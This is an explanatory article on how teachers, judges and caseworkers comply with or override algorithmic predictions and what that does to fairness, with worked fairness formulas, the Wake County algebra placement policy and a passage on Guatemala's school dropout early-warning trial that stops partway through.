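# Whether teachers, judges and caseworkers follow algorithmic predictions, and what this does to fairness

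## How a fair prediction can lead to an unfair decision

Schools, courts and welfare agencies in many places now give their staff a computer's estimate of what a person is likely to do. A school counsellor gets a list of pupils who may drop out. A judge setting bail gets a defendant's estimated risk of missing court or committing a new offence, and a child welfare worker gets a score for a family that a caller has reported. Analysts produce most of these estimates by fitting simple statistical models to old records. Staff still make the decision, and can usually disregard the estimate.

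In research on this subject, a *prediction* is an algorithm's estimate of how likely an outcome is for one person. A *recommendation* is the action that follows from it, such as placing a pupil in algebra or releasing a defendant. Staff *comply* when they take the recommended action and *override* the recommendation when they do something else. The *compliance rate* is the share of cases in which they comply. *Discretion* is their freedom to depart from the recommendation. Their *unaided decision* is the one they make, or would make, without the algorithm.

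Teachers, judges and caseworkers often don't follow an algorithm's recommendations, and they may follow them more readily for some groups than for others, which is called *selective compliance*. A tool that makes equal recommendations for two groups can therefore lead to more unequal decisions than were made before it was introduced. Most analyses of fairness miss this effect because they examine only the tool's recommendations and treat them as the final decisions.

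### From the data to the decision

Kizilcec and Lee (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Education*, divide the making and use of a prediction into measurement, model learning and action. Their example is a college that wants to predict which applicants will do well. In measurement, the college collects past students' school grades, test scores and activities, and chooses one number to represent success, perhaps the final grade average. That number can introduce unfairness. Groups may differ in their grades because some students had fewer resources for study or because graders marked them down, and the algorithm will learn the pattern whatever its cause. Using grades in Advanced Placement courses, the college-level classes that some American high schools offer, also puts applicants whose schools have none at a disadvantage. The records may also include too few people from one group. Gardner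 and colleagues (2019), cited by Kizilcec and Lee, found that dropout models were less accurate for women when most of the data came from men.

In model learning, an analyst uses software to find how the recorded features relate to the outcome, then tests the resulting model on records the software has not seen. A model can be accurate overall but inaccurate for a small group, so Gardner and colleagues recommend computing accuracy separately for each group.

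Nobody gains or loses a place until the college uses the predictions to decide on new applicants. An admissions officer may read every file and treat the prediction as one more item in it. The college may instead let officers look further only at applicants whose predicted success rate is above some threshold or, in theory, automate admissions altogether.

Nearly all fairness measures apply to the model learning stage, because the analyst already has a table of right and wrong predictions and can split it by group. The action stage has no comparable table, so judging its fairness requires knowing how a particular school responds to a prediction, for instance whether teachers pass on a warning in a way that discourages the student, or whether a chart makes a small difference in risk look large.

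### Independence, separation and sufficiency

Kizilcec and Lee explain the main fairness measures using the example of a tool that flags students likely to drop out of a course. D = 1 means that the tool flags a student, Y = 1 means that the student drops out, and G is the student's group, here men or women.

*Independence* holds when the tool flags the same share of each group:

P(D = 1 | G = men) = P(D = 1 | G = women)

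Equal flagging means flagging the same share of men and women. On a course with 100 men and 80 women, flagging 30 men and 24 women meets this standard, since both are 30%. The measure doesn't depend on who actually leaves, so the same numbers would meet it even if women dropped out more often in the first week, say because they sign up for extra courses and then choose among them.

*Separation* brings in the true outcome. Among students who will drop out, the tool must flag the same share of men and women, and among students who will stay, it must wrongly flag the same share:

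P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = men) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = women), for y = 1 and for y = 0

Both halves matter in a classroom. An instructor who sees a wrong flag may expect less of a student who was doing fine, and the student may then do worse. A struggling student who isn't flagged may get no offer of help. The half that concerns students who will drop out (y = 1) is called *equality of opportunity*. It requires that among people who truly qualify for a benefit, each group receives it at the same rate, so it suits a tool whose flag leads to help. *Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2023) uses it as the main measure.

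*Sufficiency* starts from the flag. Of the students whom the tool flags, the same share in each group must go on to drop out:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = men) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = women)

If the tool flags 30 men and 35 women, and 18 of those men and 21 of those women drop out, a flag means a 60% chance of dropping out for either sex. Kizilcec and Lee show that this guarantee, called sufficiency, is weak. Suppose that 25% of the men and 50% of the women will drop out. A tool could flag every man, along with a handful of women chosen so badly that only 25% of them will drop out. Sufficiency would hold because a flag would mean the same chance of dropping out for either sex, but every man would get help and nearly all the women who will drop out would get none.

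The measures also conflict with one another. At the same dropout rates, 25 of the 100 men and 40 of the 80 women will leave. A tool that flags 60% of the leavers and 20% of the stayers in each group satisfies separation. It flags 30 men, 15 of them wrongly, and 32 women, 8 of them wrongly. Independence fails because the tool flags 30% of the men and 40% of the women. Sufficiency fails because 50% of the flagged men and 75% of the flagged women will leave. Researchers have proved that, outside unrealistic special cases, no tool can satisfy two of these measures at once. Someone therefore has to choose between them, and Kizilcec and Lee base the choice on what will happen to a flagged student, who might get a personal tutor or be put on academic probation.

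So even the choice of a fairness measure depends on the action, yet none of the formulas accounts for what the teacher does. The Computing Community Consortium, an American body that promotes computing research, says in *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019) that fair output from an algorithm may not lead to fair decisions unless the decision-maker strictly follows the algorithm. Conversely, a tool that fails a fairness measure may still improve on what people did without it. The report cites a study by Cowgill in which algorithmic screening of résumés reduced discrimination against non-traditional candidates.

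### Using a prediction as intended

Whether staff follow a prediction depends on what counts as following it, which differs between agencies. Some agencies give staff a score as information and let them decide what to do. Early warning systems, which flag students at risk of failing or dropping out so that schools can help them, often work this way. Other agencies set a default action that goes ahead unless somebody overrides it. An agency can also turn the prediction into a rule, so that overriding it is a breach.

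The meaning of a 70% compliance rate depends on whether staff are given a rule, a default or only a score. Under a rule, it is a failure of enforcement. Under a default, it may be what the designers hoped for, provided that staff knew better in the other 30% of cases. When staff are given only a score, a researcher must decide which scores imply which action before measuring compliance, and another researcher might choose different cutoffs.

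An algorithm's output that was meant as a default can become a rule in practice, without anyone having decided that it should. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) separates fully automatic decisions, such as those of a spam filter, from partly automatic ones, in which a human decides with an algorithm's help. But according to research it quotes, people who lack the time, context or skills to judge a case often "rubber stamp" what the computer has prepared.

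Staff may also trust a tool for one task but not for another. *LearnLens* (2025) reports that teachers who tried a classroom dashboard with a language model trusted it to summarise pupils' answers and point out gaps in them, but were wary when it suggested changes to their lesson plans. They saw the summaries as coming from the data and the suggestions as going beyond it. This was a review session with only a few teachers, and the dashboard is a newer kind of tool than most early warning systems, but the distinction they drew applies to any score that comes with advice.

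Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of certain AI systems. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that the overseer's task includes protecting fundamental rights as well as catching inaccurate outputs. On that reading, an overseer who rejects an accurate but discriminatory recommendation is doing her job. The paper also raises the question of whether she must adopt the system provider's idea of fairness or may apply another.

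### The joint decision

Ge and colleagues put the combined result of tool and human into a short formula. Let U(x, a) be the probability that a decision-maker, unaided, gives a benefit to a person with features x in group a. Let R(x, a) be the probability under the algorithm's recommendation, and let c(x, a) be 1 where the decision-maker follows the recommendation and 0 where she does not. The joint decision J is then

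J(x, a) = R(x, a) where c(x, a) = 1, and U(x, a) everywhere else.

People are seldom so consistent, and Ge and colleagues therefore also give a version in which the decision-maker follows the recommendation with probability p(x, a):

J = p × R + (1 − p) × U

Suppose teachers decide which students get extra help. Among students who will struggle, teachers without a tool help 50% in group B and 30% in group A, a gap of 20 points. A tool recommends help for 60% of these students in each group, so its recommendations meet equality of opportunity exactly. The help students receive still depends on which students the teachers follow the tool's recommendations for.

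| Compliance for B | Compliance for A | Share of B helped | Share of A helped | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 50% | 30% | 20 points |
| 100% | 100% | 60% | 60% | none |
| 100% | 0% | 60% | 30% | 30 points |
| 80% | 40% | 58% | 42% | 16 points |

If teachers follow the tool for 80% of the students in group B and 40% of those in the other group, the resulting rates are 58% for B (0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 50) and 42% for the other group (0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 30). The teachers are still clearly favouring B, yet the gap is 16 percentage points, down from 20 before the tool arrived. Full compliance would close the gap, while compliance for B alone would widen it to 30 points.

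If the teachers follow the tool at rates a for group A and b for group B, written as fractions, they help 30 + 30a percent of A and 50 + 10b percent of B, so the gap is 20 + 10b − 30a percentage points. Group A can gain three times as much from the tool because the teachers were overlooking more of its students. The gap therefore widens only if the teachers follow the tool more than three times as often for B as for A. If the tool had recommended help for 50% of each group instead of 60%, no pattern of compliance could have widened the gap in this example. Ge and colleagues call this property compliance-robust fairness.

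In the row where teachers comply for B alone, no student in group A loses anything, because A stays at 30% while B rises. Kizilcec and Lee still consider an innovation less fair if it does nothing for the disadvantaged group than if it helps both groups but helps the advantaged group more. The unfairness would be more serious if the school had a fixed number of tutoring places, since extra places for B would have to come from other students and A's share could fall below 30%.

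Compliance is also harder to measure than the table suggests. The averages assume that, within each group, whether teachers follow the tool is unrelated to what they would have done without it. Suppose teachers ignore the tool entirely, but every student they help is one the tool also picked. In group B, they agree with the tool on 90% of students: the 50% they help and the 40% neither would help. In group A, they agree on 70%, made up of 30% and 40%. A researcher who counted agreements would report high and selective compliance, even though the tool had not changed any decisions.

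*Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) lists two measures: the agreement percentage, which is how often a person's decision matches the advice, and the switch percentage, which is how often people change their first decision to match it. Computing the switch percentage requires a record of the first decision from before the person saw the advice. Without that record, researchers have to estimate what people would have decided without the advice. Ge and colleagues propose estimating this from cases that the same people decided before the tool existed.

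### Knowledge, competence and trust

A teacher may override a prediction because they have information the tool lacks, misjudge the tool or dislike it. These reasons call for different remedies, but the override looks the same in the records.

The most defensible reason to override a prediction is relevant knowledge that the tool lacks. A teacher may know that a pupil with months of absences was in hospital and has now recovered. If the tool has only the attendance record, she is right to override it. Decision-makers also need to understand what the tool predicts. A dropout score estimates who is likely to leave, not who would stay if helped, and Kizilcec and Lee warn against reading a correlation as a cause. They cite a large field experiment in online higher education, published in 2020, in which even the best models for matching students to forms of support produced no better results than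 giving everyone the same support or assigning it at random.

People can rely on a tool without understanding how it works. *AI Misconception and Adoption Among Indonesian K-12 Teachers* (2026) found that teachers increasingly depended on AI systems but could only vaguely describe how those systems worked. Its sample did not represent the whole country. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) cites a cross-national survey in which teachers who understood AI better saw both more benefits and more reasons for concern, which suggests that learning more does not simply increase trust.

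Competence is the ability to tell good advice from bad. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) has a simple model that keeps it apart from trust. Let h be a person's accuracy alone and t the tool's, and suppose that the two make their errors independently. When the tool is right and the person wrong, she takes its advice at the *hit rate*, HR. When the tool is wrong and she is right, she gives way at the *false alarm rate*, FAR. The final decision is then correct with probability

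h × t + h × (1 − t) × (1 − FAR) + (1 − h) × t × HR

For example, suppose a person alone is right in 70% of cases and the tool in 80%. If she gives way to the tool half the time, whether its advice is good or bad, the two together are right in 75% of cases. A change in trust raises or lowers her acceptance of both good and bad advice. If she trusts the tool more and gives way 90% of the time, they reach 79%, but trust alone can take them no further than 80%, the tool's own accuracy. Competence lets her accept good advice more often than bad. If she accepts good advice 80% of the time and bad advice only 20% of the time, they reach 86%.

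*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) reviews experiments in which algorithmic advice could make people's predictions more accurate, but people were typically wrong about when to depart from it. Some of these experiments also found racial bias in how people used the advice. Explanations may help a little. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) found that an AI's explanations could improve performance in tutoring decisions under certain conditions, particularly for novices.

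People can trust a machine too much or too little. *Automation bias* is accepting a machine's output with too little scrutiny. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it includes both acting on a system's wrong advice and overlooking problems that the system failed to flag. For example, a teacher with a list of at-risk pupils may stop looking for others who are at risk but not on the list. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) reports that complex tasks and time pressure may increase over-reliance, and that having to answer to others for a decision reduces it. Accountability could conceivably also increase over-reliance, since *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* notes that some people may follow the computer to avoid responsibility.

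*Algorithm aversion* is giving a machine's advice less weight than its accuracy deserves. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) traces the finding to Dietvorst and colleagues, who showed in 2015 that people discount an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it does better than humans. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) notes that people may do this knowingly, even when it leaves them worse off. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) describes one reason, a suspicion that algorithms disregard a person's individual circumstances. That suspicion is often correct for a simple score built on a dozen variables, so it is hard to tell aversion from sound judgment. Aversion is also not universal. In experiments by Logg and colleagues (2019), people followed the same advice more readily when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a person, a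 tendency known as *algorithm appreciation*.

Both biases are defined relative to the accuracy of the advice, so a compliance rate alone is not enough to identify either. A judge who follows 95% of recommendations may be careless, or the recommendations may be very good.

### When doubt follows a stereotype

Distrust can widen a gap when it depends on whom the prediction is about, but it does not do so by itself. If the teachers in the worked example follow the tool for half of the students in each group, much of the tool's benefit is lost, but the gap still falls from 20 points to 10.

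Kizilcec and Lee describe an admissions officer who distrusts the system and questions its predictions only when they violate her expectations, which are stereotypes. Suppose she expects applicants from poor districts to do badly. She accepts a low prediction for such an applicant, but when the prediction is high she goes back to the file, where she will probably find some reason for doubt. Each override may look like diligent oversight, and may even be defensible on the facts of that file. Together, the overrides put the stereotype back into decisions from which an accurate prediction could have removed it. An auditor would not detect this problem by testing only the model.

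How a tool displays its predictions can encourage or discourage this habit. Holstein and Doroudi (2021), in *Equity and Artificial Intelligence in Education*, imagine two classroom tools that run on the same algorithm and differ only in how they present its output. A display that leads teachers to question their beliefs about what a pupil can do may make their decisions more equitable, but one that mainly reassures them that those beliefs are right, whether or not they are, may preserve or amplify existing inequities.

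*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that tested whether professionals make fair decisions when given fair advice. The researchers recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023. Each chose twelve times between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants came from a pool of 528 people who had earlier added up numbers in a timed task and played a game about repaying money, so a professional's pay could depend on how well a chosen applicant had done. Some professionals decided alone. Others saw grades from a "fair" statistical model that left out gender and nationality, or from a "generic" one that used both and favoured men and Germans.

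The professionals followed the fair model no more than the discriminatory one, although the researchers had told them which was which. They did not follow either very closely: even when one applicant's grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned more by always following the model. Still, the grades had some effect. Professionals who decided alone favoured women, while those who used the fair model favoured neither sex and those who used the discriminatory model favoured men. The fair model did not reduce bias by nationality.

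Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, and that they overrode the fair model in favour of the kind of applicant they preferred. Their results limit that conclusion, because a professional's stated preference for one gender or nationality influenced the choices about as much with a model as without one. The fair model therefore did not help anyone discriminate more precisely, which the researchers had considered possible, but it did not reduce the influence of those preferences either.

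A hiring experiment at the University of Washington points towards automation bias instead. Participants picked three of five candidates to interview, first alone and then with simulated AI suggestions, and their choices came to mirror the bias in the suggestions, as HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports. Which tendency prevails seems to depend a good deal on the setting. In both experiments people judged strangers from a few lines of data, whereas a teacher who places pupils in a mathematics class has often watched them work for months and answers to parents and a principal.

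## Wake County: an algebra placement score that schools came to follow

Schools in the United States usually decide who takes algebra early by weighing teachers' and counsellors' recommendations, past results and families' wishes. In 2010 the Wake County Public School System, in North Carolina, gave its middle schools a statistical prediction of pupils' skill to use in these decisions. At first about seven in ten eligible pupils took the advanced courses. Two years later more than nine in ten did, and the gaps in enrolment between pupils with the same predicted skill had nearly closed.

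Pupils usually take one math course a year, starting with Algebra I and moving through geometry, Algebra II and precalculus to calculus. On this schedule, a pupil must take Algebra I by eighth grade, at about age 13, to reach calculus by the last year of school. Before the policy, about 30% of Wake County's eighth graders took Algebra I.

The prediction came from the Education Value-Added Assessment System (EVAAS), a product of the software company SAS Institute. Its model uses a pupil's scores on earlier state tests to estimate the probability that the pupil will pass the state's Algebra I exam. If the estimate was 70% or higher, the district recommended the accelerated track: Accelerated Math in sixth grade, Pre-Algebra in seventh and Algebra I in eighth. The first two courses cover three years of ordinary mathematics in two. The district chose the cutoff, but SAS calculated the scores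 and does not publish the model.

Only a fifth to a quarter of Wake County's pupils fell below the 70% probability cutoff, so the rule recommended the track for at least 75% of pupils. The district's middle schools had been placing 40% to 44% of them on it.

### Why the district wanted a score

*Middle School Math Acceleration and Equitable Access to 8th Grade Algebra* (Dougherty, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) sets out the district's reasons for adopting the score. Black, Hispanic and low-income pupils were less likely to take advanced mathematics, and officials thought that teachers' discretion was partly responsible. Grading practices varied between courses, and staff had their own beliefs about which pupils could cope. Officials argued that teachers and counsellors might take race or family background into account even when two pupils had shown the same ability, and that a score built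 only on state tests would pick out pupils whom staff had overlooked.

Teachers' bias is not the only possible explanation. Dougherty, Goodman and colleagues (2015) point out in *Early Math Coursework and College Readiness* that families may also differ in how much they know about advanced courses or how much they want them.

The district could have removed all discretion by putting every eighth grader in algebra, but officials feared that some pupils weren't ready, and the middle schools didn't have enough teachers prepared to teach it. Similar policies had run into trouble elsewhere. *Objective course placement and college readiness* (Dougherty, Goodman and colleagues, 2017) cites research on Chicago, which began requiring algebra of all ninth graders in 1997. High-skilled pupils' grades and test scores then fell, perhaps because their new classes were less demanding.

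### From 71% to 94%

In 2010-11, the policy's first year, 71% of eligible pupils took the accelerated courses. By 2012-13, 94% did, while the placement of ineligible pupils had hardly changed. Dougherty and colleagues attribute the stronger compliance to a powerful directive from the district's superintendent. They learned of the directive through a co-author, Darryl Hill, who worked for the district and visited many of its schools. His job also means that the evaluation was not fully independent of the district.

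Some of these pupils would have taken the courses anyway, so the compliance rate overstates the score's influence. Among low-income pupils with qualifying scores, the share on the track rose from about 40% before the policy to nearly 90% after it. Among Black and Hispanic pupils with such scores, it rose from about 45% to about 90%.

Compliance was much weaker near the cutoff, where teachers were most likely to disagree with the score. Among pupils who entered sixth grade in 2012-13, the year of the 94% figure, only about 65% of those just above the cutoff were on the track, compared with 37% of those just below it. The overall figure was higher because most eligible pupils scored far above 70%, where teachers probably needed little persuading.

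Pupils and their families could also override a recommendation. Dougherty and colleagues reported in 2017 that most eligible pupils who were not on the track were absent from it because they or their families had opted out. Schools' failure to follow the rule apparently accounted for fewer than 5% of cases. This makes it hard to see how the superintendent's directive caused the rise, since an order to schools doesn't change what parents want. The directive could have worked indirectly, if doubtful teachers had been advising families to decline and then stopped. Enrolment records would not show this, because they don't distinguish refusals made on a teacher's advice from other refusals.

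Schools also followed the score selectively near the cutoff, but in a way that favoured the groups the district wanted to reach. In the first two year groups under the policy, crossing the cutoff raised placement by 26 percentage points for Black and Hispanic pupils and by 10 points for white and Asian pupils, though the second estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Dougherty and colleagues suggest that white and Asian parents may have asked schools for exceptions more often.

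### Gaps between pupils with the same score

To see whether placement had become fairer, Dougherty and colleagues compared pupils in the same school with the same EVAAS score. They measured the share of middle-school years each pupil spent on the accelerated track. The income gap is how much lower this share was for low-income pupils than for others, and the race gap is how much lower it was for Black and Hispanic pupils than for white and Asian pupils.

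| Entered sixth grade | Income gap | Race gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2008-09 | 10.5 points | 7.4 points |
| 2009-10 | 7.7 points | 4.4 points |
| 2010-11 | 7.7 points | 4.0 points |
| 2011-12 | 2.0 points | 0.5 points |
| 2012-13 | 3.2 points | 1.7 points |

Pupils in the first row were already in eighth grade when the policy began, so their placements show roughly what schools did without it. The analysis estimates the income and race gaps together, so they can be added. In the first group, low-income Black or Hispanic pupils spent a share of middle school on the track that was about 18 percentage points lower than that of better-off white or Asian schoolmates with the same score. In the last two groups, the combined gap was between 2.5 and 5 points, and the race gap alone was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

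The direction of the change is more certain than its size. The 2015 paper by Dougherty and colleagues, which used a slightly different sample, reported gaps of 8.3 points by income and 4.2 by race before the policy. The last row also covers only one year of middle school, because the data ended there.

The 2017 figures from Dougherty and colleagues imply that a large overall gap remained in the first two years of the policy, with about 44% of low-income seventh graders in Pre-Algebra against 78% of the others. Most of this gap came from the scores, because low-income pupils were much more likely to have a predicted chance below the 70% cutoff. The rule helped pupils whom schools had overlooked in the top four-fifths of the range, but did nothing for those below the cutoff.

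If a score of 70% makes a pupil qualified, the policy brought placement close to equality of opportunity, as defined earlier. But comparing pupils with equal scores leaves out any disadvantage, such as weaker teaching in primary school, that had already lowered low-income children's scores. Placement also remained far from independence, which would require equal shares of each group on the track.

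### Compliance, the rule or more places?

The timing suggests that compliance with the rule mattered more than its announcement. Pupils who entered sixth grade in 2010-11 were subject to the rule from the start of middle school, yet their income gap was as wide as the previous group's. According to Dougherty and colleagues, the district appears not to have enforced the rule for sixth graders that year. The gap dropped to 2 points only with the next group, after enforcement had begun.

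But the track was also growing. The share of all middle-school pupils on it rose to 55% in the first year and to nearly 70% in the next two. Growth that large narrows gaps almost automatically, because once 90% of eligible low-income pupils are on the track, eligible pupils from better-off families can be at most 10 points ahead. If the district had told teachers to fill the same number of places using their own judgment, the gaps would probably have narrowed too, though nobody knows by how much.

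The data can't separate schools' compliance with the recommendations from their expansion of the track, because following a recommendation meant giving a pupil a place. But the data show that the rule influenced who got the new places. Before the policy, each additional point of EVAAS score was associated with a 0.9-point increase in the share of middle school spent on the track, compared with 1.4 points for pupils who entered in 2012-13. Schools also didn't place many more ineligible pupils, as they would have if they had expanded the track without regard to the score.

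The rule was not compliance-robust. If schools had followed it only for better-off pupils, eligible low-income pupils would have stayed at 40% while the others approached 100%. The gaps narrowed only because schools and families followed the rule for nearly everyone.

The policy might have turned out differently if the number of places had been fixed. Schools could then have followed the score only by taking places from pupils whom teachers had recommended, and those pupils' parents would probably have objected. Wake County's experience is therefore weak evidence about selective programmes with limited places. There is also no comparison district, so other changes in the county's schools may have contributed to the narrowing.

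### Comparing pupils on either side of the cutoff

A sharp cutoff allows a better test, at least for pupils near it. *Regression discontinuity* compares people just above and just below a cutoff to estimate the effect of crossing it. A pupil with a 70.1% chance of passing algebra is practically the same as one with a 69.9% chance, but only the first gets a recommendation. If placement or later results jump at 70%, the recommendation is the likely cause.

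The method fails if pupils or teachers can manipulate scores to cross the 70% cutoff. Dougherty and colleagues had good reasons to think that nobody could. Pupils and teachers didn't know the formula, and the earliest pupils affected had taken some of the tests before the policy existed. Scores did not bunch just above the cutoff. Pupils on either side of it were also similar in race, sex, age and predicted results, apart from a small difference in income that the researchers attributed to chance.

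The jump in placement at the 70% cutoff shows how closely schools followed the rule. For pupils who entered sixth grade in 2009-10, crossing the cutoff added 7 percentage points to the share of middle-school years they spent on the track. Dougherty and colleagues found a larger jump in each later group, up to 28 points for those who entered in 2012-13. This is the clearest evidence that the rule itself changed placements, because a general increase in places would not produce a jump at exactly 70%. The jump reflects only part of the rule's influence, since it doesn't count pupils well above the cutoff, such as one with a score of 90%, whom a teacher would once have passed over.

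Estimating what the track did for pupils takes one more step, since many eligible pupils were not on it and some ineligible ones were. The researchers in effect divide one jump by the other:

effect of the track = jump in the outcome at 70% ÷ jump in placement at 70%

The 2017 paper uses data on 3,333 pupils within 15 points of the cutoff. Eligibility raised the share taking Pre-Algebra in seventh grade from about 12% to 36%, so the cutoff changed the track of 24 pupils in every 100. If the share who later take precalculus were 3.4 points higher just above the cutoff than just below it, the effect on the pupils who changed tracks would be 3.4 ÷ 24, or about 14 percentage points. These pupils were near the 20th percentile of skill in the county, so the result can't be used to estimate what acceleration does for stronger pupils.

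### What happened to the pupils near the cutoff

Dougherty and colleagues found no clear effect on state test scores in mathematics or reading. Their mathematics estimates are imprecise and rule out gains of more than 0.2 standard deviations, but not losses or smaller gains.

About 90% of the newly placed pupils passed Pre-Algebra, but only 11% earned an A or a B. In the 2015 paper, Dougherty and colleagues estimated that the track lowered pupils' average mathematics grade by about half a grade point in the first two year groups and by nearly a full point in the next two. This does not necessarily mean the pupils learned less, because they had moved from near the top of one class to near the bottom of another, and a teacher who grades pupils relative to their classmates would give them lower marks for the same work.

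Each year about a third of the remaining pupils left the track. The table gives the 2017 estimates of how many of the pupils put on the track by the cutoff were still on it.

| Pupils | Algebra I, 8th grade | Geometry, 9th grade | Algebra II, 10th grade | Precalculus, 11th grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 62% | 41% | 24% | 14% |
| Low-income | 50% | 34% | 14% | 5% |
| Other incomes | 89% | 64% | 52% | 41% |
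| Girls | 66% | 53% | 31% | 34% |
| Boys | 60% | 32% | 20% | none |

The figures for separate groups are rough. The 5% for low-income pupils is not statistically different from zero, and the apparent rise among girls between tenth and eleventh grade is probably noise. The difference by income is still large. The rule had nearly equalised entry to the track for pupils with the same score, but the low-income pupils it brought in were much less likely to stay. Dougherty and colleagues found no similar difference by race, although their estimates for white and Asian pupils were very imprecise.

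Better-off families may have had more resources to help a struggling child, or their children may have made more use of the tutoring the district offered to pupils scoring between 70% and 80%. Results did not change at the 80% mark, where the offer ended, so either the tutoring had little effect or few pupils used it.

The score also overestimated these pupils' chances. About 40% of those who took Algebra I in eighth grade passed the state exam, although the model had predicted a 70% chance for pupils at the cutoff. The reason is unclear because SAS keeps the model private. Pupils at this level had mostly taken algebra later, and a model trained on data from older pupils might overestimate the chances of younger ones. Teachers who doubted that a borderline pupil was ready for algebra had more reason for doubt than the score suggested.

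Even so, some pupils gained from a placement they would not otherwise have had. The track raised the share who passed geometry in ninth grade by more than 30 percentage points, and Dougherty and colleagues found a gain of about that size among Black and Hispanic pupils. It also raised results on a tenth-grade college readiness test by 13 percentile points, from about the 31st percentile. The share of pupils planning to attend a four-year college rose by 25 percentage points, from 61%. Many had left the track by then, so the researchers suggest that the early change in classmates and curriculum may explain these gains.

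The gain in precalculus is less certain. The track had raised enrolment by 14 points by eleventh grade, but some pupils on the ordinary track take the course in twelfth grade. When Dougherty and colleagues counted everyone who had taken it by the end of high school, the estimated effect was 10 points and was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

### Automatic enrolment by state law

In 2019 North Carolina passed a law that limits schools' discretion more directly. According to the NC Department of Public Instruction's *Advanced Courses in Mathematics* (2025), pupils from sixth grade upwards who reach the highest level on their most recent state mathematics test must go into the next advanced course unless a parent objects in writing. A seventh grader at that level must take high-school mathematics in eighth grade.

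Under the state law, a school can no longer keep a top scorer out, and only parents can decline the place. Schools may still admit other pupils, so a teacher's opinion still matters for anyone just below the top level. The law also uses a test result instead of a prediction, and its threshold is much higher than Wake County's was. A pupil at the 30th percentile would have qualified under the county's rule but has no guaranteed place under the state's.

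Schools placed 92% of the 70,763 pupils in grades 6 to 12 who qualified in 2025-26, down from 93% a year earlier. The rate was above 95% in eighth grade and lowest, at 75%, in twelfth grade, where some pupils had already met the mathematics requirement for graduation. Wake County, with 13,422 qualifying pupils, was one of 41 districts out of the state's 115 that placed more than 95%. Seventeen districts placed 70% or fewer, and two of those placed less than 15%. Smaller districts told the department that they had trouble finding mathematics teachers.

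Placement rates also differed between groups of pupils with the same top result. Schools placed more than 95% of qualifying Asian pupils, 92% of white pupils, 90% of Hispanic pupils and 86% of Black pupils. The rate for Black pupils had fallen by 4 percentage points in a year according to the department's tables, or by 6 according to its summary. Among qualifying pupils who were homeless or still learning English, 21% were not in an advanced course.

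*Expanding Access and Excellence* (Wilson-Norman, Shah-Coltrane and Cross, 2026), a presentation by state education officials, describes the policy as guaranteed access and lists English language arts as coming in 2027-28. The state cannot yet fully check whether schools honour the guarantee, because districts can't record a parent's written objection in its reporting system. The NC Department of Public Instruction therefore can't tell how many of the 5,557 qualifying pupils who were not in an advanced course in 2025-26 had a parent who turned the place down, and how many had a school that failed to provide it.

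## Guatemala: giving schools the names of pupils at risk

Early warning systems often identify pupils at risk without specifying what schools should do for them, unlike Wake County's score, which was tied to a place in an advanced class. In 2018 Guatemala's Ministry of Education tested such a system, a list of pupils likely to drop out, in a randomised trial of 4,000 public primary schools. Training staff to help pupils stay in school reduced dropout slightly. Also giving schools the list made no detectable difference to overall dropout, though it may have changed which pupils benefited.

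Education in Guatemala is compulsory through ninth grade, but nearly 40% of sixth graders leave school before finishing ninth. Most leave between sixth grade, the last year of primary school, and seventh, the first of lower secondary. The government and the World Bank designed a programme for this stage, the National Strategy for Successful Transition, known by its Spanish acronym ENTRE.

*Scalable Early Warning Systems for School Dropout Prevention* (Haimovich, Vazquez and Adelman, 2021) explains why primary schools were doing little to prevent dropout. Staff knew few ways to help and had little information on who was at risk. They also had other priorities. Principals ranked reducing dropout third of five tasks, and a pupil who fails to start seventh grade has already left primary school. Haimovich and Adelman work for the World Bank, so the evaluation was not fully independent of the programme.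 An October 2025 update, *Preventing School Dropout at Scale*, added M. Romero as a fourth author, but the results below are from the June 2021 version.

### The model's list and the schools' own flags

The list came from a simple model, a set of linear regressions on records the ministry already kept, including pupils' grades, age and sex. The model correctly identified 82% of the sixth graders who would drop out within the next year. *Predicting School Dropout with Administrative Data*, by Adelman, Haimovich and colleagues, had reported that similar models in Guatemala and Honduras identified 80% of dropouts, performing as well as models used in the United States.

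The ministry already required principals and teachers to flag pupils at risk. On average, they flagged fewer than 5% of those who later dropped out between primary and lower secondary school.

The difference between 82% and 5% exaggerates how little the staff knew. Reporting a pupil created several administrative tasks for the teacher and the principal, and Haimovich and colleagues acknowledge that this may have led staff to report too few pupils. The 5% measures how many future dropouts staff reported, and they may have recognised many more. The 82% is also an incomplete measure of accuracy because it leaves out the pupils the model wrongly predicted would drop out, so a model that listed every pupil would score 100%.

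### Four groups of a thousand schools

Haimovich and colleagues drew the 4,000 schools at random from 6,037 that were eligible and assigned 1,000 to each of four groups:

- The control group received nothing.
- The training group received a half-day session for the principal and the sixth-grade teacher, a short guide, and a letter from the Minister of Education urging the principal to act.
- The list group received all of that and a list of the school's sixth graders at high risk of dropping out.
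- The reminder group received the training, the list and five monthly messages on the online portal that principals use for administration. The first message promised public recognition for the schools that made the most progress.

About 70 ministry staff ran the sessions, mostly in late May and early June 2018. The sessions covered common reasons for leaving school, such as lack of money, motivation or family support, and what a teacher could do about each. Participants practised explaining to pupils how much more people earn if they stay in school. They also learned where to find scholarship forms and why poor families might need help to fill them in.

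Trainers told all three groups to concentrate on pupils at risk and to judge for themselves who those pupils were. Comparing the training group with the list group therefore tests whether a prediction adds anything to the judgment of staff who are already trying to identify pupils at risk.

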